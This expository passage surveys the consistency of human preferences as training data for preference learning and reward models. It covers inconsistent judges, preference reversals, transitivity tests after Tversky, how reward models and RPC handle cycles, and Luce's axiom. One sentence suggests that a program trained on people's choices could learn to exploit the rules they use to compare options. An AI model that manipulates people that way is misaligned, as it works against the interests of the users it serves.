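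Another objection is that a better statistical model of noise could handle the problem, for example by giving each judge a separate error rate. They reply that someone with no opinion and someone whose opinion depends on the wording need different treatment, and that inconsistent judges lean towards rating content as less harmful. The second point depends on the measure that penalises judges for distinguishing between prompts. They also point out that a developer can limit the cost of checking by repeating a small share of the questions. They concede that nobody yet knows how widespread the problem is or whether excluding inconsistent judges produces better reward models, and they accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

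### Is comparing steadier than rating?

Comparing two wines side by side removes the effect of drift in a judge's standards, but not of changes in her impression of each wine. If the impressions have variance σ² and the standards have variance τ², the difference between ratings from two days has variance 2σ² + 2τ², and comparing side by side reduces this to 2σ². Comparing should therefore help a lot if most of the variation comes from changing standards, and hardly at all if it comes from changing impressions.

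Some schools and exam boards already mark essays by comparative judgement. Teachers see two essays at a time and choose the better one, and a model like Bradley–Terry turns their choices into scores. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that this is more reliable than marking complex work against a list of criteria (a rubric) and takes less mental effort. It also warns that markers can agree with each other because they all respond to the same superficial features.

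Researchers disagree about how reliable comparative judgement is. A common measure is the share of the variation in the fitted scores that the model doesn't attribute to error. To save time, some systems choose pairs adaptively, matching essays that have done equally well so far. Suppose all the essays are equally good and the teachers choose at random. Some essays will win their first few comparisons by luck, and the system will then match them with other lucky winners. Further wins count for more because they are against opponents with high scores. This spreads the fitted scores further apart and raises the reliability figure. Tom Bramley, a researcher at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, found in 2015 that simulated judges who answered at random could produce a high reliability figure in this way.

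A safer check is to split the judges into two groups, calculate scores from each group and see how well they match. Zhao, Lin and colleagues did this in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) with 15 experts on Chinese painting. Five experts judged each of three categories of 50 paintings. They scored every painting from 1 to 5 and compared the same 612 pairs, with ties allowed, separately for brushwork, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Across repeated splits, the two groups' rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 for comparisons and 0.76 for ratings.

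They also used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for complete agreement. It averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, equivalent to average correlations between pairs of experts of about 0.74 and 0.62. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. Part of the reason could be that each expert made 612 comparisons but gave only 50 scores for each quality, and that a five-point scale leaves many paintings tied. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still did better with equal numbers of judgements. But the experiment measured agreement between experts, so it doesn't show whether an expert would make the same comparison again, or whether comparisons would be more repeatable than ratings.

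*JudgmentBench* tests validity instead. Yang and colleagues told a language model to write responses to 30 legal tasks that were excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision and analytical depth. Then 51 lawyers either compared the responses or scored them with a rubric written by legal experts. The response written to the higher standard won 66.9% of the comparisons, but it got the higher rubric score in only 54.2% of pairs, counting ties as half. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for a rubric score.

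Combining the lawyers' answers made the difference much larger. The average correlation with the intended order of the three levels was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. There were about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels in each task. If each comparison is right 67% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. A modest advantage in single judgements can therefore become large when many are combined.

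However, the better responses also tended to be longer. To test how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the lower-quality responses to be longer than the better ones, and lawyers judged 300 such pairs. The researchers estimate that about 66% of the advantage above chance in the original comparisons was associated with length. That advantage was 16.9 percentage points, so only about 5.7 would remain, close to the rubric's advantage of 4.2 points, which was not adjusted for length.

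The estimate assumes that being longer helps a good response as much as being shorter hurts it. It also doesn't show that the lawyers were biased, since a thorough legal analysis may need more words. But if the extra words were mostly padding, comparisons were little better than the rubric at recognising quality.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

So far we have assumed that comparing and rating are two ways of measuring the same preference. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments that cast doubt on this. They studied pairs of bets like these:

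- Bet A gives a 90% chance of winning £4.
- Bet B gives a 30% chance of winning £14.

Many people choose a safer bet over a long shot, but when asked to price each bet, they ask more for the long shot. This is called preference reversal. For example, someone might choose the safer bet, A, over the long shot, B, but price A at £3.50 and B at £5. If we treat the prices as preferences, the person's preferences form a cycle, because they prefer A to B, value B at £5, prefer £5 to £3.50, and value A at £3.50.

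Random errors alone don't easily explain these reversals. If people were just careless, we would expect them to choose the long shot but put a higher price on the safe bet about as often as they did the opposite. In the experiments, most reversals involved choosing the safe bet but putting a higher price on the long shot. One explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, which favours the long shot, while choosing draws more attention to the chance of winning. The form of the answer seems to matter. When experimenters ask people to state a bet's value as a probability instead of a price, and also allow for some randomness in choice, they can account for the reversals.

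Practice, such as trading in a market, may not rid people of such habits. The economist Sugden and co-authors ran a repeated-market experiment on preference reversal, and their results raise doubts about whether repeated markets in general reveal preferences free of such anomalies.

This means a judge can give the same answers every time she compares and every time she rates, yet her comparisons can order the items one way and her ratings the opposite way. Asking her again can't show which order to train on. The problem isn't limited to gambles. Zhao and colleagues cite a finding that ratings and rankings from the same people disagree on a substantial fraction of items.

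### Errors around a preference, or no preference yet

A judge who changes her answer when asked the same question again may have a fixed preference that she sometimes fails to express, as Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier assumed in 2003. Or she may form a preference only when asked, and may form a different one the next time. Slovic called this the construction of preference.

Repeat rates do little to distinguish these two interpretations. A judge who has a fixed preference about every pair and expresses it correctly 90% of the time will repeat herself in 82% of cases. So will a judge who has firm preferences about 64% of pairs and none about the rest, where she answers at random, because she repeats herself on all of the 64% and, by chance, on half of the other 36%. Asking every question three times doesn't help, because both judges give three matching answers 73% of the time. With four answers,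 the first judge gives the same answer every time for 66% of pairs and the second for 69%, so we would need many pairs to tell them apart.

With enough answers, a program that learns from these judges can find which item the first judge prefers in every pair. For the second judge, more answers about the undecided pairs only show more precisely that she has no preference.

Real people may be like the second judge on some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Philip Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, in which many people's answers to the same political questions months apart were close to random. They still accept that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference and train on it. That works best if the contexts in the training data resemble those in which people will use the system. If the judge prefers short answers when she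 is busy and long ones when she isn't, the percentage of short answers she chooses depends on how often we ask her when she is busy.

A judge may also reverse a choice because they like both options equally. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, gave 308 people 15 sets of two to four gambles and showed them each set five times. For each person, they treated all the gambles chosen from the same set as equally good and checked whether a single stable ranking, with ties allowed, could explain all the person's choices. It could for 80 people (26%), but for 46 of them only because ties were allowed.

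A reversal doesn't always mean that the judge is indifferent. Dohmen and Gerasimou quote a 1959 warning by Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak that treating every reversal this way would "probably make indifference all-pervasive". A judge who has a clear preference in every pair and expresses it correctly 90% of the time will reverse herself at least once in five attempts for 41% of pairs, and at least once in twenty attempts for 88%, so we would count more ties the more often we asked her.

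In the same experiment, the share of people whose choices fitted a ranking without ties rose from 34% in the first round to 57.5% in the last, without any feedback, and participants' decisions became about two and a half times as fast. If people have fixed preferences, practice may simply have reduced their errors. If they construct their preferences, they may have spent the first round working out what they wanted and then remembered it. Spicer and colleagues' finding that people increasingly followed simple rules fits the second explanation somewhat better, since practice brought their choices no closer to expected utility. But a simple rule, such as avoiding losses, could also be a person's real preference.

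### Building a preference with the person

If people construct their preferences anyway, we could help them do it well, which is the approach of multiple criteria decision aiding. Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe it as a process in which an analyst and a decision maker build the preferences together by exploring the options and discussing what matters. The result is a recommendation that the person understands and accepts, rather than an estimate of preferences they already had.

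Preference learning often begins with comparisons. Suppose a restaurant buyer wants to rank wines by taste and value for money, each scored out of 10. She finds it hard to say how much each score should count, so an analyst asks her to compare a few wines she knows well. A program gives taste a weight of w and value for money a weight of 1 − w, and works out which values of w fit her answers.

| Wines (taste, value) | Her answer | What follows |
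| --- | --- | --- |
| A (8, 4) or B (5, 6) | A | w is above 0.4 |
| C (9, 2) or D (7, 5) | D | w is below 0.6 |
| E (8, 3) or F (6, 6) | not asked | F is better for every w between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| G (7, 4) or H (6, 5) | not asked | G is better if w is above 0.5, H if it is below |

Two answers are enough to put F ahead of E but not to order G and H. The analyst shows the buyer these results. If she is surprised that F beats E, she may realise that she cares more about taste than she thought, and change her answer about C and D. She may also decide that the two criteria leave out something important, such as how well the wine goes with the menu. They repeat the process until she accepts the recommendation or decides to reformulate the problem. Słowiński calls this loop constructive preference learning in *Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding by Constructive Preference Learning*. Real applications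 use more criteria, and formulas that are more flexible than a weighted sum.

If the buyer gives opposite answers on Monday and Friday, RPC uses both as training data to estimate a probability. In decision aiding, the second answer can replace the first, because she may have learned something in between.

Some contradictions are also obvious immediately. If she prefers one wine to another that is better in both taste and value, her answer conflicts with the criteria she has accepted. Hüllermeier and Słowiński explain that the analyst then either has the answer corrected or uses a method that represents the conflict explicitly, whereas machine learning normally treats such conflicts as noise.

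This approach takes the decision maker's time and attention, and fatigue limits how many comparisons she can make. It suits one buyer or a small committee better than thousands of anonymous workers whose answers train a reward model for everyone. It is also hard to test, because there is no correct answer to compare the result with and, according to Hüllermeier and Słowiński, the decision maker's own learning can't be measured. Analysts instead rely on whether she is satisfied and whether the recommendation stays the same when the model changes slightly.

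But the process may have steered the buyer even if she is satisfied. Hüllermeier and Słowiński acknowledge that interactive methods introduce some bias of their own and lead to different results. If she had started with a different pair of wines, or worked with a different analyst, she might have built a different preference and been just as happy with it.

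## Transitivity: whether preferences run in circles

A judge who always answers the same question the same way can still answer in a cycle, preferring the Malbec to the Chardonnay, the Chardonnay to the Sauvignon, and the Sauvignon to the Malbec. Of the eight possible combinations of answers to these three comparisons, six match a ranking and two are cycles.

A single cycle may just be a mistake. To test whether the preferences themselves are cyclic, researchers ask about each pair many times and record how often the judge gives each answer. They then need a definition of transitivity that applies to probabilities, and there are several.

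### Transitivity for probabilities

Suppose a judge prefers a to b with probability 0.8 and b to c with probability 0.6. The conditions below differ in how often she must then prefer a to c.

| Condition | What it requires of p(a≻c) | In this case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry | The odds of the other two pairs, multiplied | exactly 0.857 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least the larger of the other two probabilities | at least 0.8 |
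| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least the smaller of the other two | at least 0.6 |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least one half | at least 0.5 |
| Triangle condition | At least the sum of the other two, minus 1 | at least 0.4 |

Under Bradley–Terry, if the odds that a judge prefers a to b are 4 to 1 and the odds for b over c are 3 to 2, the odds for a over c are their product, 6 to 1, which is a probability of 6/7. The three kinds of stochastic transitivity apply only if the judge prefers a to b and b to c at least half the time, whereas the triangle condition applies to any three probabilities. Strong transitivity implies moderate transitivity, which implies both weak transitivity and the triangle condition. Neither of those two implies the other.

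The triangle condition follows from the assumption that each answer comes from some ranking. The judge's ranking fails to put a ahead of b with probability 1 − p(a≻b), and fails to put b ahead of c with probability 1 − p(b≻c). The probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of these two, so the ranking puts a ahead of b and b ahead of c with probability at least p(a≻b) + p(b≻c) − 1. Any such ranking also puts a ahead of c, so p(a≻c) has the same lower bound.

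Hüllermeier and colleagues gave a longer proof of the condition that also proves the converse for three labels. If the probabilities satisfy the condition whichever label we call a, b or c, some mixture of rankings produces them. In the example, p(a≻c) is exactly 0.4 if the judge ranks them a ≻ b ≻ c on 40% of occasions, c ≻ a ≻ b on another 40% and b ≻ c ≻ a on the remaining 20%.

This judge has a proper ranking on every occasion, yet she prefers a to b 80% of the time, b to c 60% of the time and c to a 60% of the time. Her majority preferences form a cycle, which violates weak transitivity. In the simplest such case, the rankings a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ c ≻ a and c ≻ a ≻ b each have probability 1/3, and a ≻ b, b ≻ c and c ≻ a each hold in two of the three rankings. The triangle condition still holds, because p(a≻c) is 1/3, equal to the required minimum of 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. Majority votes among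 people with different rankings can form cycles for the same reason.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a thesis adviser who meets her student at whichever of two places is nearer to the room where she has just taught. She teaches in three buildings each week, and over the term her choices among three meeting places form a majority cycle, although she always follows the same sensible rule. A second adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. These choices satisfy weak transitivity, unlike the first adviser's, but no mixture of rankings can produce them, because the first two rates would require A to beat C at least 80% of the time.

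RPC's outputs should also meet the triangle condition, but they may violate it because RPC trains its classifiers separately. Hüllermeier and colleagues concede that separate training is therefore "not fully legitimate", but in their experience violations were not very likely. One repair they suggest is to raise any output that is too low until the condition holds.

### Counting cycles

The oldest way to measure a judge's consistency is to ask about every pair once and count the circular triads, the sets of three alternatives whose comparisons form a cycle. The statistician Maurice Kendall and the psychologist Bernard Babington Smith proposed this in 1940. The count depends only on how many comparisons each alternative wins. In every set of three that isn't circular, one alternative beats both of the others, and an alternative with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 sets. If five wines win 4,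 2, 2, 2 and 0 comparisons, then 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9 of the ten possible sets aren't circular, which leaves one circular triad.

If a judge's answers contain no circular triads, they fit a ranking, but higher counts are hard to interpret. For an odd number k of alternatives, the largest share of triads that can be circular is (k + 1)/(4(k − 2)). This is 50% for five alternatives, 33% for 11 and 26% for 101, while coin flips produce 25% on average. With a long list, the count hardly distinguishes a judge who is as cyclical as possible from one who answers at random.

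The number of circular triads also depends heavily on which answer breaks the order. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who compares objects numbered from 0 to 101 and prefers the higher number in every pair but one. There is one circular triad if the exception is that she prefers 0 to 2, but there are 100 if it is that she prefers 0 to 101.

### Tversky's gambles

By the late 1960s, researchers had run several experiments to look for violations of weak transitivity in people's preferences, but had found no conclusive ones. The psychologist Amos Tversky thought they were unlikely to find cycles unless they used a theory to work out where to look. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) starts from a rule that an employer might use. The employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise, so if two candidates differ by three IQ points or less, the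 more experienced one gets the job.

Suppose the candidates have IQs of 120, 123 and 126, and six, four and two years of experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because those differences in IQ are too small to count and the employer goes by experience instead. But the first and third differ by six IQ points, which is enough to count, so the employer prefers the third to the first.

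Tversky designed five gambles to bring out the same habit. Each offered one prize and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring gambles had discs that looked almost the same, so Tversky expected some people to choose the one with the larger prize. The discs for a and e were plainly different, so he expected the same people to choose e for its better chance of winning.

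In a preliminary session, 18 Harvard students chose three times between each pair of neighbours and between a and e. The main experiment included only the eight who preferred the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and also preferred e to a. They came once a week for five weeks and, over that time, chose 20 times between the two gambles in each pair, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers. At the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

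The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight participants violated weak transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and Tversky judged the violations statistically significant for five of them. In an interview afterwards, one participant described the rule almost exactly, but when asked whether it could lead to cycles, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

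The experiment can show that cycles are possible, but not how common they are, because Tversky chose both the gambles and the participants to produce cycles. Small changes to the gambles made a large difference to how many people met the entry criterion. Of 36 other students, 13 met it with the original gambles, six when the chances of winning were further apart, and eight when the prizes were closer together.

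A second experiment used imaginary college applicants with scores for intellect, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky again kept only the students who seemed to follow the rule, 15 out of 36, and designed new sets of applicants around the size of difference each student tended to ignore. Cycles made up 31% of the sets of three, compared with the 20% he would have expected if the students' preferences were transitive and they sometimes made errors.

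Cycles don't require the judge to ignore anything. Suppose three wines have these scores for taste, value and how well they suit the food:

- A: 2, 1, 0
- B: 1, 0, 2
- C: 0, 2, 1

The judge compares the wines one quality at a time, and a two-point advantage counts four times as much to her as a one-point advantage. B loses to A by one point on taste and one on value but wins by two on food, so she prefers B. For the same reason, she prefers C to B and A to C. Tversky proved that when people add up advantages in this way over three or more qualities, their preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if each advantage counts in proportion to its size.

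Cycles are a possible drawback of asking for comparisons, since separate scores can't form them. Tversky suggested that people are more likely to evaluate options as wholes when they see them one at a time, and quality by quality when the information is presented that way. Showing two wines side by side makes it easier to compare them quality by quality, so it may encourage cycles.

### Whether changing rankings explain the cycles

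Tversky's conclusion relied on weak transitivity, which a judge can violate just by changing her ranking from time to time, as the adviser with three classrooms does. His statistical test was also faulty, because the standard calculation doesn't work for conditions stated as inequalities. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne repeated the analysis with a correct test and found only one significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's article over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

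They tested the triangle condition instead, the same one that Hüllermeier and colleagues had derived for label ranking. For up to five alternatives, choice probabilities that satisfy it can always come from a mixture of rankings. For six or more, the condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient. The first participant chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60%, so a should have beaten e at least 30% of the time, or six times in 20, but it did so only three times. Six of the eight participants' percentages broke the condition somewhere, but only one participant's did so by more than chance could easily explain.

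Regenwetter and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 18 students, whom they did not screen. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of five gambles. One set was Tversky's with the prizes adjusted for inflation, another had equal average winnings, and the third offered prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Out of 54 sets of choices, only two violated the triangle condition significantly, and both came from the same student. In 36 of the sets the percentages met the condition exactly. (The article's text gives 23, but its own table of results shows 36.)

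This is good evidence that most people's choices between such gambles are compatible with changing rankings. It is weaker evidence that the students had rankings at all, because someone who flips a coin for every answer also meets the triangle condition, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. One student's answers to the second set contained 49 cycles in 200 sets of three, close to the 50 or so expected from coin flips, yet this student's percentages fitted perfectly.

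The test also fails to detect some real cycles. Suppose a judge always prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, but gives the wrong answer with probability e. Her choices break the triangle condition only if e is less than 2(1 − e) − 1, or below one third. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated that their test would reject 77% of alternatives drawn at random from outside the condition, but that figure doesn't cover careless judges with cyclical preferences, because their percentages can meet the condition.

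### Looking at patterns instead of percentages

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected that percentages for separate pairs discard the most useful information. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) gives examples like the two judges below, who each compare three alternatives in 100 rounds.

| | First judge | Second judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds with a ≻ b ≻ c | 33 | 0 |
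| Rounds with c ≻ a ≻ b | 33 | 0 |
| Rounds with b ≻ c ≻ a | 34 | 0 |
| Rounds with the cycle a ≻ b, b ≻ c, c ≻ a | 0 | 66 |
| Rounds with the opposite cycle | 0 | 34 |
| Prefers a to b | 66% | 66% |
| Prefers b to c | 67% | 66% |
| Prefers c to a | 67% | 66% |

The first judge is transitive in every round and the second in none, but their percentages are nearly identical. Both violate weak transitivity and satisfy the triangle condition. Only the pattern of answers within each round distinguishes them. Tversky's data survive only as totals for each pair, so nobody can check which judge his participants resembled.

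Regenwetter and colleagues assumed that a judge draws a new ranking for every answer, independently of her earlier answers. Under that assumption, a judge with three equally likely rankings produces a cycle in a third of rounds, because the three answers in a round may come from different rankings. Birnbaum doubted the assumption. A person who recently chose a over b seems more likely than usual to choose a again.

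He proposed a different model, in which a judge keeps the same preferences throughout a round but sometimes gives the wrong answer. Asking every question twice in a round makes it possible to estimate the error rate, because how often her two answers differ depends on how often she errs, not on which option she prefers. The program jointly estimates these error rates and the share of rounds in which each of the eight possible preference patterns, including both cycles, is the true one.

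The model itself assumes that errors are independent and that preferences do not change during a round. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) defended the earlier analysis in *Reply*. They objected that Birnbaum's tests of independence have unknown false-alarm rates, and that the tests' results did not replicate within the same participant.

The two sides disagreed more about statistics than about whether people's preferences are transitive. Birnbaum accepted in 2011 that the evidence against transitivity was "underwhelming", and *Risky decision making* (2016) reports very few people, if any, with truly intransitive preferences.

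Stronger evidence of cycles has come from gambles built on a mathematical paradox. Each gamble below has three equally likely prizes, in pounds:

- X pays 15, 15 or 3.
- Y pays 10, 10 or 10.
- Z pays 27, 5 or 5.

If someone plays two of these gambles independently, X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Anyone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2016) reports that cycles can be the most common pattern of choice among gambles of this kind.

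Butler and Pogrebna had 100 people make each choice twice, for 11 sets of three gambles. In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, Birnbaum (2020) found convincing cycles in three of the sets, but in the opposite direction from the one predicted. In the set of gambles X, Y and Z, 26 people preferred Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z both times. If all 100 had chosen by flipping coins, one or two would be expected to do so. Nobody repeated the predicted cycle. The 26 repeated theirs even though they had to rank the three gambles between the two rounds of choices, which forces a transitive order.

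After allowing for errors, Birnbaum estimated that 51% of people truly had cyclical preferences about these three gambles, and 18% on average across all 11 sets. The 51% is less certain than the count of 26, because the model fitted that set of gambles poorly. Still, a mixture of rankings and independent slips can't easily explain these results. They also show that a theory can correctly predict cyclical preferences but be wrong about their cause, since almost nobody consistently picked the more likely winner.

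### Is it irrational to have cyclical preferences?

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. Suppose the judge who prefers the Malbec to the Chardonnay, the Chardonnay to the Sauvignon and the Sauvignon to the Malbec has a glass of Chardonnay. She should be willing to pay, say, 20p to swap it for the Malbec. She should then pay another 20p to swap the Malbec for the Sauvignon, and another 20p to swap the Sauvignon for the Chardonnay. She now has the wine she started with and 60p less, and the same trades can be repeated.

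The main objection is that if she knows which offers will follow, she can refuse the first one or stop after the second. The argument therefore shows that it is unwise to act on each preference as if the choice were her last, but not that she is wrong to have those preferences.

A judge whose ranking changes from evening to evening may also pay for three swaps and end up with the wine she started with. But each time she gets the wine she prefers that evening, so she has not wasted her money in the same way.

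Tversky called transitivity one of the most compelling principles of rational behaviour, and pointed out another problem with cycles. If an employer compares candidates two at a time, keeping the winner for the next comparison, a cycle among three candidates means that the last one considered gets the job. Most of his participants also thought that people's preferences should be transitive, and some found it hard to believe that their own had not been.

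He nevertheless doubted that the participants' behaviour was irrational. Weighing every feature of every option takes effort, and a rule that ignores small differences usually gives nearly the same answer for less work. It fails badly only when someone arranges the options to exploit it, as he had done.

Circular preferences can also arise by accident in everyday life. Tversky describes a car buyer who adds power steering, a radio and power brakes to a $2,089 car because each extra seems cheap beside the total. Once the price reaches $2,593, the buyer would rather have the plain car. Salespeople may well know this, and a program trained to produce the options people choose could likewise learn to exploit the rules they use to compare them.

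Hüllermeier and Słowiński remark that a model with intransitive preferences "might be desirable" in some situations, because such behaviour is common in animals and humans. They cite Tversky's experiment, which is weaker support than it seemed in 1969. Whether a program should reproduce cycles also depends on its purpose. A program that predicts which of two wines a customer will order should reproduce the customer's choices, cycles included, but one that recommends a wine out of three has to choose even if the customer's preferences form a cycle.

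### What learning programs do with cycles

RPC resolves cycles through its vote. For the judge who prefers a to b with probability 0.8, b to c with 0.6 and c to a with 0.6, the Borda scores are 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 for a, 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for b and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 for c. RPC therefore predicts a ≻ c ≻ b. Any ranking must contradict at least one of her majority preferences, and this one contradicts two because the large margin of a over b outweighs both of the small ones. Hüllermeier and colleagues compare this to a round-robin sports tournament, in which individual results needn't match the final table.

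The ranking doesn't show the cycle. If each probability around the cycle is 2/3, every alternative has a Borda score of 1, just as it would if the judge had no preferences. A program can distinguish these two judges if it stores the separate preference probabilities, but not if it stores only the totals.

Reward models that give each response a single score can't represent cycles either, and filtering their training data may remove cycles before training starts. To build the reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues first trained a model on preference labels that people had verified. One of their filters then kept a new pair only if its label agreed with this model and with at least one further check, by language models or by another reward model. A model with one score per response can agree with at most two of the three labels in a three-response cycle, so the filter removes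 at least one of those pairs, even though it doesn't check for cycles.

Liu and colleagues also reversed labels in the discarded data and added these pairs to the training set, which raised the average score of their largest Llama-based model on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. So many of the discarded labels were probably wrong, at least by the standards of the benchmarks. But a filter like this can't distinguish a sincere cyclical preference from a careless answer, and the gain doesn't show how many of the discarded labels were of each kind.

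A general preference model represents cycles by giving each response a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, the list has two numbers, so each response can be drawn as an arrow on a flat surface. The model predicts that a beats b if the shorter turn from a to b is anticlockwise. If a = (a₁, a₂) and b = (b₁, b₂), the log-odds of a ≻ b are a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. Suppose a, b and c are arrows of length 1, spaced evenly anticlockwise around a circle. The model then predicts that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with log-odds of 0.87, or a probability of 0.70.

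Such a model doesn't identify a best response, so the developer needs another way to choose. Nash-style methods treat the choice as a game in which two players each pick a response and the judge decides who wins. The goal is a mixture of responses that wins at least half the time against any opponent. Such a mixture always exists. For the judge with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, it is 20% a, 20% b and 60% c. If a response has an even chance against itself, this mixture beats a, for example, with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.5.

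The Nash mixture gives the most weight to c, whereas RPC ranks a first. If the preferences come from the three rankings described earlier, a is in first or second place 80% of the time and c only 60%, so a is the safer choice for someone who cares about position. The Nash mixture suits someone who cares only about winning direct comparisons. The Nash method always picks a Condorcet winner when there is one, but RPC may not.

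Liu and colleagues found lower averages for other training formulas, but this is weak evidence about whether representing cycles helps. A benchmark that uses each response in only one pair can't contain a cycle, and neither can one that compares a single good response with several bad ones. A model with one score per response could in principle get every answer right on such benchmarks, so they don't test whether a model can represent cycles. A fair test would need people to compare every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt, more than once.

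If a cycle comes from changing circumstances, a program may not need to represent it. The adviser's choices form a cycle only because the student doesn't know where the adviser teaches each day. With the day of the week as a feature, RPC could learn one ranking for Mondays, another for Wednesdays and another for Fridays, and each would be transitive.

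## Effects of the other options and of presentation

A customer who prefers the Chardonnay to the Malbec when those are the only two wines may still order the Malbec once the list includes a third. A test of transitivity can miss this, because her answers about pairs needn't form a cycle. Context independence rules it out by requiring that the order of a and b not depend on the other options or on how the two are presented.

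*Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2018) formally defines what it means for rankings not to depend on the other options. If *a* ranks ahead of *b* in one set of alternatives, it must also rank ahead of *b* in every other set that contains both. A program that gives each alternative a single score and sorts by score always meets this condition, even if the judge does not.

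They point out that "context" can also mean the circumstances of a choice, such as the film genre for which someone ranks actors. A judge who prefers the Malbec with steak and the Chardonnay with fish doesn't violate context independence in the sense used here, because the meal is a feature of the case, and label ranking already allows preferences to depend on such features.

### Debreu's recordings and the two buses

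Luce's rule that options are chosen in proportion to their strength rests on the axiom that the ratio between the chances of picking a and b is the same in every set that contains both. The ratio must therefore equal p(a≻b)/p(b≻a), its value when a and b are the only options. Under this rule, a new product in a shop takes sales from the others in proportion to their existing shares. If a Malbec sells 60 bottles and a Chardonnay 40, and a new wine takes 10 of those 100 sales, the Malbec should keep 54 and the Chardonnay 36.

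The economist Gerard Debreu gave a counterexample to Luce's axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book. A listener has one recording of Debussy's string quartet and two of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony, by the same orchestra under different conductors. The listener is indifferent between the two Beethovens and chooses the Debussy over either with probability 3/5. These figures fit strengths of 3 for the Debussy and 2 for each Beethoven, so Luce's axiom determines the choice probabilities when all three are available.

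| Recording | Luce's axiom | If the listener first picks a composer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debussy | 3/7 (43%) | 60% |
| Beethoven, first conductor | 2/7 (29%) | 20% |
| Beethoven, second conductor | 2/7 (29%) | 20% |

According to Luce's axiom, a listener who usually chooses Debussy over Beethoven will usually choose Beethoven once there are two nearly identical Beethoven options. In the better-known version, a commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time, and the company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The axiom predicts one third for each, so the car's share falls from 50% to 33%. More plausibly, the car keeps 50% and each bus gets 25%, which changes the ratio of car to red bus from 1:1 to 2:1. This is the similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles.

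Luce's axiom can fail in these examples even if every person has a stable, rational ranking that doesn't depend on which options are offered. If half of all commuters rank the car above both buses and the other half rank it below both, the car gets 50% whether one bus or both are available.

It is still a problem for anyone who wants to predict choices from pairs. Suppose that 40% of listeners prefer the Debussy to both Beethovens, while the other 60% prefer both Beethovens to the Debussy and divide equally between them. Each Beethoven beats the Debussy in 60% of comparisons. The Borda scores are 1.1 for each Beethoven and 0.8 for the Debussy, so RPC ranks the Debussy last. Yet when listeners choose from all three, 40% pick the Debussy and only 30% pick each Beethoven. A population that follows Luce's model, with strengths of 2 for the Debussy and 3 for each Beethoven, gives the same answers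 about pairs, but only 25% of its members pick the Debussy from the full list. Pairwise comparisons therefore can't show which population the shop has, however many it collects.

### Compromises and decoys

However, differences between people's rankings can't explain every effect of adding an option. If someone ranks a wine first in a large set, it is also first in any smaller set that contains it. So if each choice comes from some fixed ranking, adding an option can never raise the share of an existing one. This property is called regularity, and Luce wrote in 1977 that it was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had disproved.

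The compromise effect casts doubt on the assumption of fixed rankings without violating regularity. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Tversky and Simonson with cameras of low, medium and high price and quality. People who could choose only the low or the medium camera divided about equally. When the expensive camera was also available, about a quarter chose the low one, half still chose the medium one and a quarter chose the expensive one. Fixed rankings could produce these figures only if everyone who chose the expensive camera liked the low one second best. More likely, the medium camera became more attractive because it was now in the middle.

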